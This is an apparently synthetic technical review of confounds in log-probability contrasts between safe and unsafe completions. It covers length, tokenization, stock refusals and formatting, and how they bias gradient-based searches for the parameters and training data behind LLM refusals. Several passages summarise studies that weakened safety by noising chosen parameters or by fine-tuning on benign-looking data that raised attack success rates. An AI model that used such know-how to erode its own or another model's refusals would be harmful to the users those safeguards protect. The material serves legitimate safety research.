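# Confounds in log-probability comparisons of safe and unsafe completions

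## What a log-probability contrast is and what it is used to find

Chat models learn during training to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers want to know which parts of a model, and which of its training examples, produce those refusals. A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow a prompt, so a common approach is to take a harmful request, write one refusal and one compliant answer, and compute the probability the model assigns to each. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the log-probability contrast. Researchers then use its gradient, which measures how the contrast responds to small changes in the model, to rank parameters or training examples by their supposed role in refusal.

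Suppose a user asks a model for an email that tricks an office worker into giving up a password. The refusal is "I can't help with that." The compliant answer is a three-hundred-word email with a subject line, a fake invoice number and a deadline. A higher probability for the refusal could reflect a tendency to refuse, but the differences in length, tone, vocabulary and topic also affect the score. It is hard to work out how much of the contrast is due to refusal. Few studies have addressed this question directly, and most of the evidence comes from work with other aims, such as filtering training data or repairing prompts.

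### From token probabilities to a contrast

A completion is text that follows a prompt, whether the model wrote it or a researcher supplied it for scoring. When the prompt is a harmful request, a safe completion declines or redirects, and an unsafe completion complies.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model spreads a total probability of one over its whole vocabulary. Write $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of completion $y$, after prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The logarithm of this number is the token log-probability: zero for a token the model is certain of, and more negative the more surprising the token is. Adding up all $T$ tokens gives the summed log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability of the completion as a whole:

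$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, $\bar S = S/T$. Perplexity is $\exp(-\bar S)$, and low perplexity means predictable text.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured the log-probability of one fixed refusal, "I can't fulfill that request.", after the original and rewritten versions of 658 prompts. The summed log-probability of its seven tokens averaged −24.5 after the original prompts (−3.5 per token, a perplexity of about 33) and −8.4 after the rewritten ones (−1.2 per token, a perplexity of about 3.3). The refusal was thus roughly ten million times more likely after the rewritten prompts. Yet the study had chosen these prompts because a phrase detector found no refusal in the model's own replies to the rewritten versions. The two results are compatible because a log-probability of −8.4 is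 still only about one chance in 4,300, and the fixed sentence is only one of many ways to refuse.

The contrast sets two completions against each other after the same prompt:

$$C(x) = S(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - S(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x),$$

or the same expression with $\bar S$ in place of $S$. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a summed contrast of 2.3 means that the safe completion is ten times likelier than the unsafe one. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) distinguishes the sign of such a margin, which shows only which text the model favours, from its size, and warns that the size is sensitive to length, rare tokens and very improbable sequences. Even the sign is not safe from length. If the refusal to write the phishing email averages −1 over 7 tokens and the email −0.5 over 400, the summed contrast favours the refusal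 by 193 and the mean contrast favours the email by 0.5.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith call the mean version the "margin of safety" in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*. In one example, a user asks an assistant to confirm the last four digits of a client's social security number. The safe completion begins "I'm unable to help with confirming SSN digits" and gives privacy as the reason. The unsafe completion is "The last four digits of the client's SSN are 4829." A positive margin means that the model assigns the safe completion a higher average log-probability per token. Tang and colleagues hypothesise that prompts with larger margins will lead to safer behaviour when the model generates text freely.

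Their worked example reports that editing the prompt raised the margin by 14.41, which looks more like a sum than a per-token average. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, so even a uniform random guess would give each token a log-probability of about -11.8. This matters little for their argument, but readers comparing margins across papers have to check whether each paper used a sum or an average.

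### Gradients and influence

A model has millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a score is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. Together, the entries give the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the score fastest.

Training uses the same object. The loss on a text is its negative summed log-probability, $\ell(z) = -S(z)$, and a step of gradient descent on a training example $z$ moves the parameters a little way against the gradient of its loss. With learning rate $\eta$, which sets the length of the step,

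$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

What does this step do to some other text $z'$? For a small move, the change in the loss on $z'$ is close to the gradient of that loss multiplied, entry by entry, with the move, and then added up:

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(z') - \ell(z') \approx \nabla \ell(z') \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta) = -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z') \cdot \nabla \ell(z).$$

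One gradient step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about the learning rate times the inner product of their loss gradients. This product is the first-order influence score. The step makes $z'$ more likely if the gradients point the same way and less likely if they point in opposite ways. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up the score over every step that used $z$ and call the total TracIn.

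The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Garima and colleagues tested the approximation on a 240,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits, and predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.978 across 100 test images. This is reassuring for a very small model. In practice nobody stores every training step, so the usual version adds up inner products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this shortcut may reduce accuracy.

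Influence functions, a related family of methods, estimate what would happen if an example had counted for slightly more throughout training. They insert the inverse of a curvature matrix, $H^{-1}$, between the two gradients, and they work for any differentiable quantity $f$. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, for example, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) set $f$ to the mean log-probability of responses that decline to answer unanswerable questions. They stress that a positive score predicts only the effect of a tiny increase in an example's weight.

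Now replace the single text $z'$ with a contrast. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

$$\nabla C(x) = \nabla S(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - \nabla S(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x).$$

A training step on $z$ therefore changes the contrast by about $\eta\, \nabla C(x) \cdot \nabla S(z)$. Each gradient on the right is a sum over all tokens, including those for commas, list markers and invoice numbers. If the two completions open with identical tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly. From the first differing token onwards, the terms need not cancel, even for a word that occurs in both texts, because the words before it differ. So every difference between the two texts enters the gradient, including differences unrelated to refusal.

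The subtraction still removes much of what the two scores share. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracked a model's average raw scores for two word lists, one typical of complying and one of refusing, and found that they rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.979. Either list alone would mostly have measured that shared movement. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues similarly that when two fixed continuations of one prompt are compared, the prompt's difficulty and topic affect both scores and cancel. It says that length cancels too, which can be true only if the continuations are equally long. The study does match their lengths, because the margin between the scores otherwise grows with length.

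Contrasts also appear inside training itself. A preference pair consists of a prompt with a chosen and a rejected completion; in safety training the chosen one is often a refusal. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on such pairs by widening the gap between the two log-probabilities, measured against a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. *BSO* (2026) writes out the quantity that DPO-style methods push up, here with the safe completion as the chosen one:

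$$u = \beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the model's summed contrast minus the reference model's, all multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The reference model never changes, so it affects only the size of each pair's gradient and not its direction, which is that of $\nabla C(x)$. A property that happens to separate chosen from rejected completions therefore helps determine how the pair changes the model's parameters.

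### Words, parameters and training examples

Researchers put these scores to three uses, and the choice decides what a result can mean.

Some researchers use the contrast to find which words in the prompt are responsible for the model's preference. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applied this idea to language models. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", one can ask why the model continues with "barking", or why it continues with "barking" instead of "crying". Plain gradient methods tend to attribute the prediction to the word just before it, and the contrastive question gives a more specific answer. Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to safety without gradients, by deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time and recomputing the margin. In the social security case, removing a sentence that conveyed urgency improved the margin most, and removing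 an instruction to protect personal data worsened it most.

Others look for the parameters behind refusal. They again use a first-order approximation, in which changing parameter $\theta_i$ by $\Delta\theta_i$ changes a score by about its gradient entry times $\Delta\theta_i$. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* that ranking parameters by gradient size alone assumes that all of them vary equally, and multiplying by the parameter's own value assumes that large ones vary more. They instead weight the gradient by the spread of the parameter values. They also replace the loss on fixed texts with a judge model's estimate of how safe the model's own replies are. Adding noise to the top 1% of parameters on their list raised the success rate of harmful requests against Llama3-8B-it from 15.3% to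 59.1%, while lists from older methods reached at most 37.6%. Because they changed both the weighting and the target, this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from replacing the fixed texts.

*Imprint Reader* (2026) is closer to a contrast. It took gradients from two opposed target completions and used each to choose 0.5% of Qwen3-14B's weights to prune. The first target was a claim to have learned to refuse harmful requests, and the second was a claim to have relaxed that tendency. Pruning raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1% with the first target and lowered it to 55.4% with the second. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the second was very small.

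Other studies trace refusal, or its loss, to training examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) looked for harmless-seeming examples that weaken a model's safety when it trains on them. It first ranked examples by the inner product of their gradients with those of harmful completions. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples, which should have been the safest, also made the model easier to attack. The paper suggested that "other confounding factors" might be responsible, and subtracted the inner product with the gradients of safe completions from each example's score. This raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples from 46.6% to 66.5% for the Alpaca dataset, and from 4.9% to 53.3% for Dolly.

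That is good but not conclusive evidence for using two texts instead of one. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) went back to ranking examples by their alignment with unsafe responses alone. They removed the top-ranked 20% of a dataset of 939,343 examples and got safer models than with the two-sided method. Their score also covers the whole text of each example, while the two-sided score covers ten tokens of the response, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the subtraction.

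A contrast can also sort training examples directly, with no inner product. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares each example's completion with a generic refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and gives the example less weight in training when the refusal is relatively likely under the model. In one test this step cut the share of harmful replies from 13.0% to 4.4%. The score is summed over tokens, and it can compare a worked solution to a maths problem with a five-word refusal.

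### When a difference is a confound

A confound is a property that differs between the safe and unsafe texts and affects the score but is not the property the researcher is looking for. Whether a property is a confound therefore depends on the question. Suppose a contrast leads to training examples full of phishing emails. This list is useful to a researcher who wants to know where a model learned about phishing, but not to one looking for the examples that taught it to refuse. A model can know a great deal about phishing and still refuse, and a model never trained to refuse might have produced much the same list. Whether wording is a confound also depends on the question. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a model may refuse more because refusing in general has become more likely or because one particular sentence has. A developer who wants to get rid of a stock phrase is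 looking for that sentence, but it is a confound for anyone studying the decision to refuse.

The same problem arises with prompts. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) looked for the user's words that push a conversation towards an unsafe outcome, using a model trained partly on harmful conversations paired with benign ones that share a scenario. Deleting the 15% of the user's words that the model chose changed a safety classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe in 50.6% of 926 conversations. Deleting words that merely looked risky did so in 7.2%, which was worse than the 17.7% for words chosen at random. In this test, alarming vocabulary was a poor guide to what made a conversation unsafe, although it can help show what the conversation is about.

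How much length and phrasing distort a contrast depends on how the contrast is used, as well as on the question it is meant to answer. When Tang and colleagues delete a sentence from a prompt, they score the same two completions before and after, so any fixed advantage one completion has from its length or phrasing cancels out. Ranking parameters by $\nabla C(x)$ involves no before-and-after comparison, so if the completions are a five-word refusal and a three-hundred-word email, the ranking will partly reflect how the parameters affect email writing.

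## Why neither a sum nor an average removes the effect of length

Refusals are usually short and compliant answers usually long. No token can have a log-probability above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, and comparing sums tends to favour the refusal whatever the model would do. Dividing by the number of tokens puts the two texts on the same scale, but it also makes each token count for more in a shorter text.

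### A worked example

In an invented example, a refusal has 10 tokens, the first with a log-probability of −0.2 and the other nine with −0.1 each. A compliant answer to the same prompt has 200 tokens, the first with −6 and the other 199 with −0.5 each. The two texts differ from the first token, where the model gives the refusal's opening a probability of 82% and the answer's opening 0.25%, so it will usually refuse.

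The refusal's log-probabilities add up to −1.1 and the answer's to −105.5, so the summed contrast is 104.4. The averages are −0.11 and −0.5275, so the mean contrast is 0.4175. Both contrasts are positive, as they should be, but the first tokens contribute only 5.8 of the 104.4 and 0.01 of the 0.4175. They add so little to the mean contrast because averaging divides the refusal's first-token log-probability of −0.2 by 10 and the answer's −6 by 200, which leaves −0.02 and −0.03. The rest of each contrast comes from the later tokens and reflects how predictable each text is once it has begun.

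If the two first-token values are swapped, so that the refusal opens at −6 and the answer at −0.2, with all other values unchanged, the model will usually comply. The summed contrast drops to 92.8 but still favours refusal. The mean contrast falls to −0.19, which correctly favours the answer, but only because the refusal is short. If the refusal had 50 tokens, perhaps because it added an apology and some advice, with every token after the first still at −0.1, the mean contrast after the swap would be 0.28, which wrongly favours refusal.

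| Refusal | What the model usually does | Summed contrast | Mean contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | refuses | 104.4 | 0.42 |
| 10 tokens | complies | 92.8 | −0.19 |
| 50 tokens | refuses | 100.4 | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens | complies | 88.8 | 0.28 |

With these values, the mean contrast reveals compliance only if the refusal has 14 tokens or fewer. With the 10-token refusal, the summed contrast reveals it only if the answer has 14 tokens or fewer.

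A compromise is to divide the sum by a power of the length, $T^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum and $\alpha = 1$ the mean. *What Language is This?* (2026), a study of software that identifies the language of a text, uses this form for its length correction and sets $\alpha$ to 1. In the example, no single value of $\alpha$ works for both refusal lengths. The sign is right both before and after the swap only if $\alpha$ lies between 0.89 and 1.52 for the 10-token refusal, and between 1.60 and 2.19 for the 50-token refusal.

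Changes in the contrast are more informative than its level. The swap lowers the summed contrast by 11.6 whether the refusal has 10 tokens or 50, exactly twice the 5.8 gap between the first tokens. It lowers the mean contrast by 0.61 with the short refusal and by 0.15 with the long one. So when Tang and colleagues compare margins before and after editing a prompt, the size of the change in the mean still depends on the texts' length. The sum also depends on length, because an edit to a real prompt will shift the later tokens slightly, and a shift of only 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over a 200-token answer. Scoring only the opening tokens would avoid much of this, though real refusals can open in many ways.

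### How words split into tokens

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers keep common words whole and cut rarer ones into pieces. Suppose a word has a log-probability of −4 as a single token. Cut in two, it might have −3.9 for the first piece and −0.1 for the second, since the beginning of a word often makes the rest easy to predict. The sum is −4 either way, but the average per token is −4 for the whole word and −2 for the split one. A text with many split words therefore gets a higher average because it contains more easily predicted tokens.

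Refusals mostly use common words such as "sorry" and "help", while a technical answer is full of names and specialist terms, so this bias will often, but not always, favour the answer. If the tokenizer cuts an invoice number into digits, for example, each digit may be as hard to guess as the one before.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether small language models (14 million to 410 million parameters) assign a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject of a sentence. For some verbs, the plural ("admire") is one token and the singular ("admires") is two. They added the log-probabilities of the two tokens and analysed these verbs separately from those with one token for each form. Early in training, the models assigned a higher probability to the one-token plural. The extra token may not be the reason, because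 the plural is also the more frequent form, and it was similarly favoured early in training for most verbs whose two forms were one token each.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) did not divide scores by token count, because it compared models with different tokenizers and the normalised scores would have depended strongly on how each tokenizer split the sentences. The study instead checked whether the sentences each model scored higher had fewer tokens than the ones it scored lower. It found significant differences for some models but no systematic pattern. Anyone who uses a log-probability contrast can run the same check with little effort.

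Summing is less sensitive to the tokenizer, but still affected by it. In principle, splitting a sentence into different tokens only divides the same total probability differently, but a model learns from text that the tokenizer has already split, and this affects the total. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimated the effect of giving a string of characters its own entry in the vocabulary. Strings with an entry had an average log-probability of −7.72. Without one, they would have averaged −10.60, making them about 17 times less probable.

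The effect of length may still be small in practice where token counts are close. When the software in *What Language is This?* misidentified a text of under 30 characters, the text had fewer tokens under the chosen language than under the true one in 20% of cases, more in 15%, and the same number in 65%. But the software was scoring the same short text under every language, while a refusal and a compliant answer are different texts that can differ in length by hundreds of tokens.

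### Why short texts have large gradients

Rankings of parameters and training examples use gradients, and length affects those too. The gradient of a mean log-probability is the average of the gradients of its tokens. Suppose that each token's gradient consists of a part $\mu$ that the whole text shares, perhaps because of its topic, plus random noise that is independent from one token to the next and has total variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging cancels some of the noise, and the more tokens there are, the more it cancels. The expected squared norm (the squared size) of the average gradient $\bar g$ over $T$ tokens is

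$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

For a sum, the corresponding quantity is $T^2 \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + T\sigma^2$, which grows with length.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 100. Averaging then inflates the influence of short texts, because the average gradient has a norm of about 3.3 for a 10-token text and about 1.2 for a 200-token text, although the shared part is the same size in both. Summing instead inflates the influence of long texts, with norms of about 33 for the 10-token text and 245 for the 200-token text.

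The gradient of a contrast between a 10-token refusal and a 200-token answer includes noise from both texts. If all tokens are equally noisy, the answer supplies 95% of the noise when log-probabilities are summed, and the refusal supplies 95% when they are averaged. Where noise dominates, a ranking of parameters by the summed contrast will mostly reflect how the answer happens to be worded, and a ranking by the mean contrast will mostly reflect the wording of that particular refusal.

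The choice between a sum and an average also arises in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, compares ways of combining token losses into a single loss. Averaging the loss within each response gives each token of a short response a larger gradient than each token of a long one (0.25 against 0.14 in the book's example).

Real tokens differ in how noisy they are. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of a token's log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token. Tokens that the model predicts confidently therefore have small gradients, and the later tokens of a stock refusal are mostly like this. In the worked example before the swap, allowing for this factor alone would cut the refusal's share of the noise in the mean contrast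 from 95% to 59% and raise the answer's share in the summed contrast to more than 99%.

Yu and colleagues also measured how averaging affects evidence concentrated in a few tokens. They fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact, and tested whether gradient scores could find those documents. In one test, ordinary scores over all tokens recovered 1% of the documents. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document recovered 30%, and also removing the $1-p$ factor recovered all of them. The test used facts, not refusals, but the tokens that determine whether a response refuses or complies are also few, and averaging obscured them similarly in the worked example.

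Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *LESS*, which uses gradients to choose training data. They wanted to find the 5% of about 270,000 examples that would most help a model with a given task, so they ranked the examples by their influence scores on a few samples of the task. Because they averaged the loss over tokens, gradient norms fell as completions got longer. The norm of the parameter update from their optimiser, Adam, also fell, even though Adam rescales the step for each parameter.

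Their remedy was to replace the inner product in the influence score with the cosine similarity, which divides it by the norms of both gradients, so that only direction counts. They compared the two versions on three tasks, using Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Score, random data | Score, inner product | Score, cosine | Average tokens, inner product | Average tokens, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11 | 15 |
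| TydiQA (short answers from a passage) | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 20 | 44 |
| BBH (step-by-step reasoning) | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19 | 101 |

Random examples averaged 105 tokens, so selecting by inner product favored very short texts, and training on these was hardly better than training on random ones. Selecting by cosine gave better results on all three tasks.

Normalisation did not make the selected examples equally long, and perhaps it should not have, because the tasks call for answers of different lengths. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) analysed the examples that Xia and colleagues had selected with the cosine. For the multiple-choice task, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full collection. Length can thus still affect selection through the format of an answer, even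 after normalisation has removed the effect of gradient size.

Short answers dominate under the averaged loss that both studies use. Kim and colleagues describe the cosine as a way to stop long answers from dominating through large gradients, but that risk comes with a summed loss.

Under the noise model, the cosine reverses the bias. Noise makes up a larger part of a short text's gradient, so dividing by the norm reduces its score more. With the same invented numbers and a target gradient that points exactly along the shared part, the 10-token text would score about 0.30 and the 200-token text about 0.82, although the shared part is identical.

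Xia and colleagues proposed this noise model but doubted it, because the tokens of a text are related in meaning and their noise is therefore unlikely to be independent. If the noise in different tokens tends to point the same way, averaging cancels less of it, and the norm falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Their measurements show that the norm falls but don't identify the cause.

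It is also debatable whether a large gradient is an error. If training averages the loss over each example, a step on a short example moves the parameters further. Xia and colleagues therefore see the bias as a reason to select individual tokens instead of whole texts, rather than as a failure of the influence formula, though selecting tokens required too much computation when they wrote. Dividing by the norm discards how much an example will change the model and keeps only the direction of the change. Someone looking for the examples that produced most of a model's refusals needs to know both the size and the direction.

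### Length and damage to safety

Two studies from 2026 make it possible to compare gradient size with actual harm. Both scored ordinary, harmless-looking training examples by how much they were predicted to weaken a model's refusals, then fine-tuned models on the examples to test the predictions. They reached opposite results on length.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, used gradients to score the risk of training examples. They computed how one training step on an example would change the parameters, and compared that change with two reference directions. The "danger" direction is how the parameters move when the model trains on harmful answers, and the "safety" direction is how they move under DPO on safety data. An example's risk score is how much its update points in the danger direction minus how much it points in the safety direction.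 They then split 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of instructions with responses, into five groups by score and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group. For each group, they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmful reply.

When they left the size of the updates in the score, the highest-scoring group had the shortest responses, averaging 12 tokens, and the scores did not predict the damage. The attack success rates, from the highest-scoring group to the lowest, were 13.1%, 31.6%, 41.3%, 16.9% and 0.6%. They also sorted the examples by response length alone. The group with the shortest responses, averaging 3 tokens, did the least damage of the five, with an attack success rate of 1.82%. There was no consistent relationship between length and damage, so the high scores of short responses did not indicate danger in this experiment.

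The scores worked much better after Wang and colleagues divided the update to each weight matrix by its norm. Attack success rates then fell steadily from 71.3% in the highest-scoring group to 2.6% in the lowest. They attribute the improvement to removing length bias. This explanation is plausible, but dividing by the norm also removes the effect of every other cause of large updates and makes each weight matrix count equally, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

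Their explanation for the bias differs from the noise model. The shortest responses had average losses between 2 and 12, while medium and long ones mostly had losses between 1 and 4. The excess came from the first token, which is hard to predict because there is no response yet to go on, and from the marker that ends a short response, which gets a low probability because the model predicts more text. A long response spreads these two losses over many tokens.

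If the cause were independent noise, some short responses should rank near the top and others near the bottom, because such noise has no preferred direction. Wang and colleagues instead found that short responses had high scores and longer ones lower scores, which suggests that the gradients of short responses have something in common. The end marker can also distort a contrast directly. If it had a log-probability of −6, including it would lower the mean log-probability of the 10-token refusal in the worked example by about 0.5, but that of the 200-token answer by only 0.03.

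The low figure for 3-token responses comes from one model and one dataset, and it may not mean that the model still refused. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that training on very short answers made Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe, but also made its replies very short. A classifier that looks for harmful content may have little to flag in a reply of a few words.

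Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataShield* that their riskiest examples were the longer ones. Their score uses activations, a model's internal values as it processes text, instead of gradients. They subtracted the average activations over refusals from the average over harmful answers to the same requests, and called the difference the compliance direction. A training example gets a high score if its response lies further along this direction than the model's own reply would. They estimate where that reply would lie from the end of the prompt.

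The score did identify damaging examples. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples, Llama3-8B had an attack success rate of 91% on one benchmark, compared with 37% for random examples and 2% for the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. For all three models Zhang and colleagues tested, the high-scoring examples had much longer responses than the low-scoring ones.

The study did not compare long and short responses to the same kind of task, so this result does not show that long responses cause the damage. The high-scoring examples were more often brainstorming tasks and open questions, and open questions tend to get longer answers. The low-scoring examples were more often classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. For example, one high-scoring response is a long reflection on being a parent, while one low-scoring response just says that cats do not have wings.

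Length may also have affected the compliance direction itself. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so the difference between their average activations could partly reflect length. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They checked the direction on several datasets, two of which paired brief acceptances such as "Sure! Allow me to" with brief refusals such as "I cannot comply with that". Across all the datasets, the average position along the direction had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the average compliance rating from GPT-4. But a correlation between dataset averages doesn't show how well the direction separates the brief pairs on their own.

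The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In both, fine-tuning on the groups with short Dolly responses did little damage. Their scores differ because gradients of unadjusted size rank short responses as the most dangerous, while average activations rank them as the least. Someone who looked only at the top of each ranking could conclude from the first that short examples weaken refusal and from the second that long ones do. The fine-tuning results support neither conclusion, since Wang and colleagues found no consistent trend with length and Zhang and colleagues did not vary length on its own. Testing whether length itself matters would require long and short responses to the same tasks, matched in everything else.

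## How stock refusals, formatting and authorship change the score

Two completions of equal length can still differ in how predictable they are. Refusals tend to follow a few formulas, longer answers have their own layout and tone, and the two texts often come from different authors. Each of these differences can shift the log-probability contrast even when the model's tendency to refuse stays the same.

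### Stock refusals

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe, and a researcher scores the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model is very unlikely to start its reply this way, so the first token might have a log-probability of −9. After the first few words, the rest of the sentence is almost as predictable as it would be if the user had asked how to build a bomb. If the other eleven tokens average −0.1, the mean log-probability per token is −0.84 and the perplexity is 2.3, which is low for a reply that the model would almost never give.

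Models learn stock refusals from repetitive training data. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), every harmful request in the safety training set is paired with a refusal picked at random from 20 fixed sentences, such as "I can't assist with that." A model that learned this set perfectly would give each sentence a probability of 1/20 after any harmful request, for a summed log-probability of −3.0. An equally clear refusal from outside the list would score far lower.

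Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how repetitive such data are. They compared about 100,000 completions from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 from ordinary instruction data, leaving out the prompts because training computes the loss only on completions. They used three measures. The first is token entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the text that is token $i$. It is low when a few tokens account for most of the text. The second is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens divided by the total number of pairs, and the third is the average share of distinct tokens within 50-token segments.

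| Completions | Token entropy | Distinct pairs | Distinct tokens per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% | 67.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% | 63.7% |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3% | 65.9% |
| Control | 12.05 | 20.5% | 75.3% |

If the entropies are in bits, WildJailbreak is about as varied as a text that draws evenly on 580 tokens, and the control is about as varied as one that draws evenly on 4,200. The paper's abstract gives the WildJailbreak figures for safety data in general, but the three safety sets average a less extreme 10.1 for entropy and 10.1% for distinct pairs. The share of distinct pairs also falls as a collection gets longer, which can skew the comparison because the four sets are matched by number of completions rather than tokens. The segment measure avoids this problem and shows a smaller gap. Several of the control's most frequent phrases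 are Spanish, which probably adds to its variety.

Safety data can include compliant answers as well as refusals. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) drew both from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. If the completions that Liu and colleagues analysed include some of these compliant answers, refusals alone may be even more repetitive than the table suggests.

Liu and colleagues also computed perplexity with Tülu 3 models, openly documented chat models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Safety completions had a lower average perplexity than general ones, but they varied more and had a heavier tail, meaning more of them were extremely unpredictable. The paper plots these results without giving exact values, and attributes the low average to memorised refusal templates. The tail also matters for a contrast, because a few unusual refusals can dominate an average and their less predictable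 tokens tend to have larger gradients.

Repeated text also makes gradients point the same way. This is easiest to see in the model's last layer, where a matrix $W$ turns the internal state $h$ into a score for each possible next token. Let $p$ be the list of next-token probabilities, and $e_y$ a list with a one for the actual token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to $W$ is $(e_y - p)h^\top$. For two tokens $y$ and $y'$ in different examples, the inner product of these gradients is

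$$\big[(e_y - p)\cdot(e_{y'} - p')\big]\,(h \cdot h').$$

When two examples contain the same refusal, its tokens match at every position, and the identical preceding words tend to make the internal states similar. Suppose the model gives five possible next words a probability of 20% each in both examples. The first factor is then 0.8 if both texts continue with the same word and −0.2 if they continue with different words. A training step on "I can't" can therefore make "I won't" less likely, although both are refusals. The gradients for earlier layers are more complicated, but they also start from the difference $e_y - p$.

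Gradients from refusal examples may therefore cluster because the refusals use identical text. A request about fraud and one about medication could fall in the same cluster because both examples end in the same sentence. Researchers can check for this by attaching that sentence to harmless requests, or by comparing refusals that share no wording.

However, the wording of a refusal can't always be separated from the decision to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the structure of the safety responses, and tested them on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of one set when the safety responses contained only an explanation of the risk, 39% when a stock refusal came before the explanation, and 55% when that refusal was worded in 15 different ways.

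Replacing the refusal with a fixed "Thank you for asking!" gave 44%, almost as low as the stock refusal. The phrase has nothing to do with declining, but it began every safety response, so the model could learn to begin them with it. All four versions complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. In models like these, a contrast that locates a stock phrase may have located part of what triggers refusals, including those of harmless questions.

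### Layout and tone

If a user asks how to pick a lock, the refusal may be a sentence of plain prose and the answer a numbered list with bold headings. After item 1, the number 2 is almost certain to follow. Predictable tokens like this raise the answer's mean log-probability, even if the model would not have started the list.

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compared answers to the same questions in different styles. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Mistral-7B's perplexity was 4.29 on step-by-step answers, 4.55 on deliberately redundant ones and 6.28 on direct ones. The step-by-step and direct styles differ by 0.38 in log-probability per token, nearly as much as the mean contrast of 0.42 in the worked example about length. Yet on some tasks the model was very unlikely to produce a step-by-step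 or redundant answer on its own, so a style can have low perplexity even if the model rarely produces it.

These preferences depend on what comes before the answer. When Ren and colleagues added a direct answer to another question to the prompt as a style example, the perplexities of direct and step-by-step answers became almost equal, at 5.96 and 5.97. They propose using the model's own reply to another question as the example, so that the score reflects the style the model would use. This could also reduce layout bias in a safety contrast, but only if the example neither refuses nor complies with a harmful request. An example that refuses would probably make the next refusal more likely.

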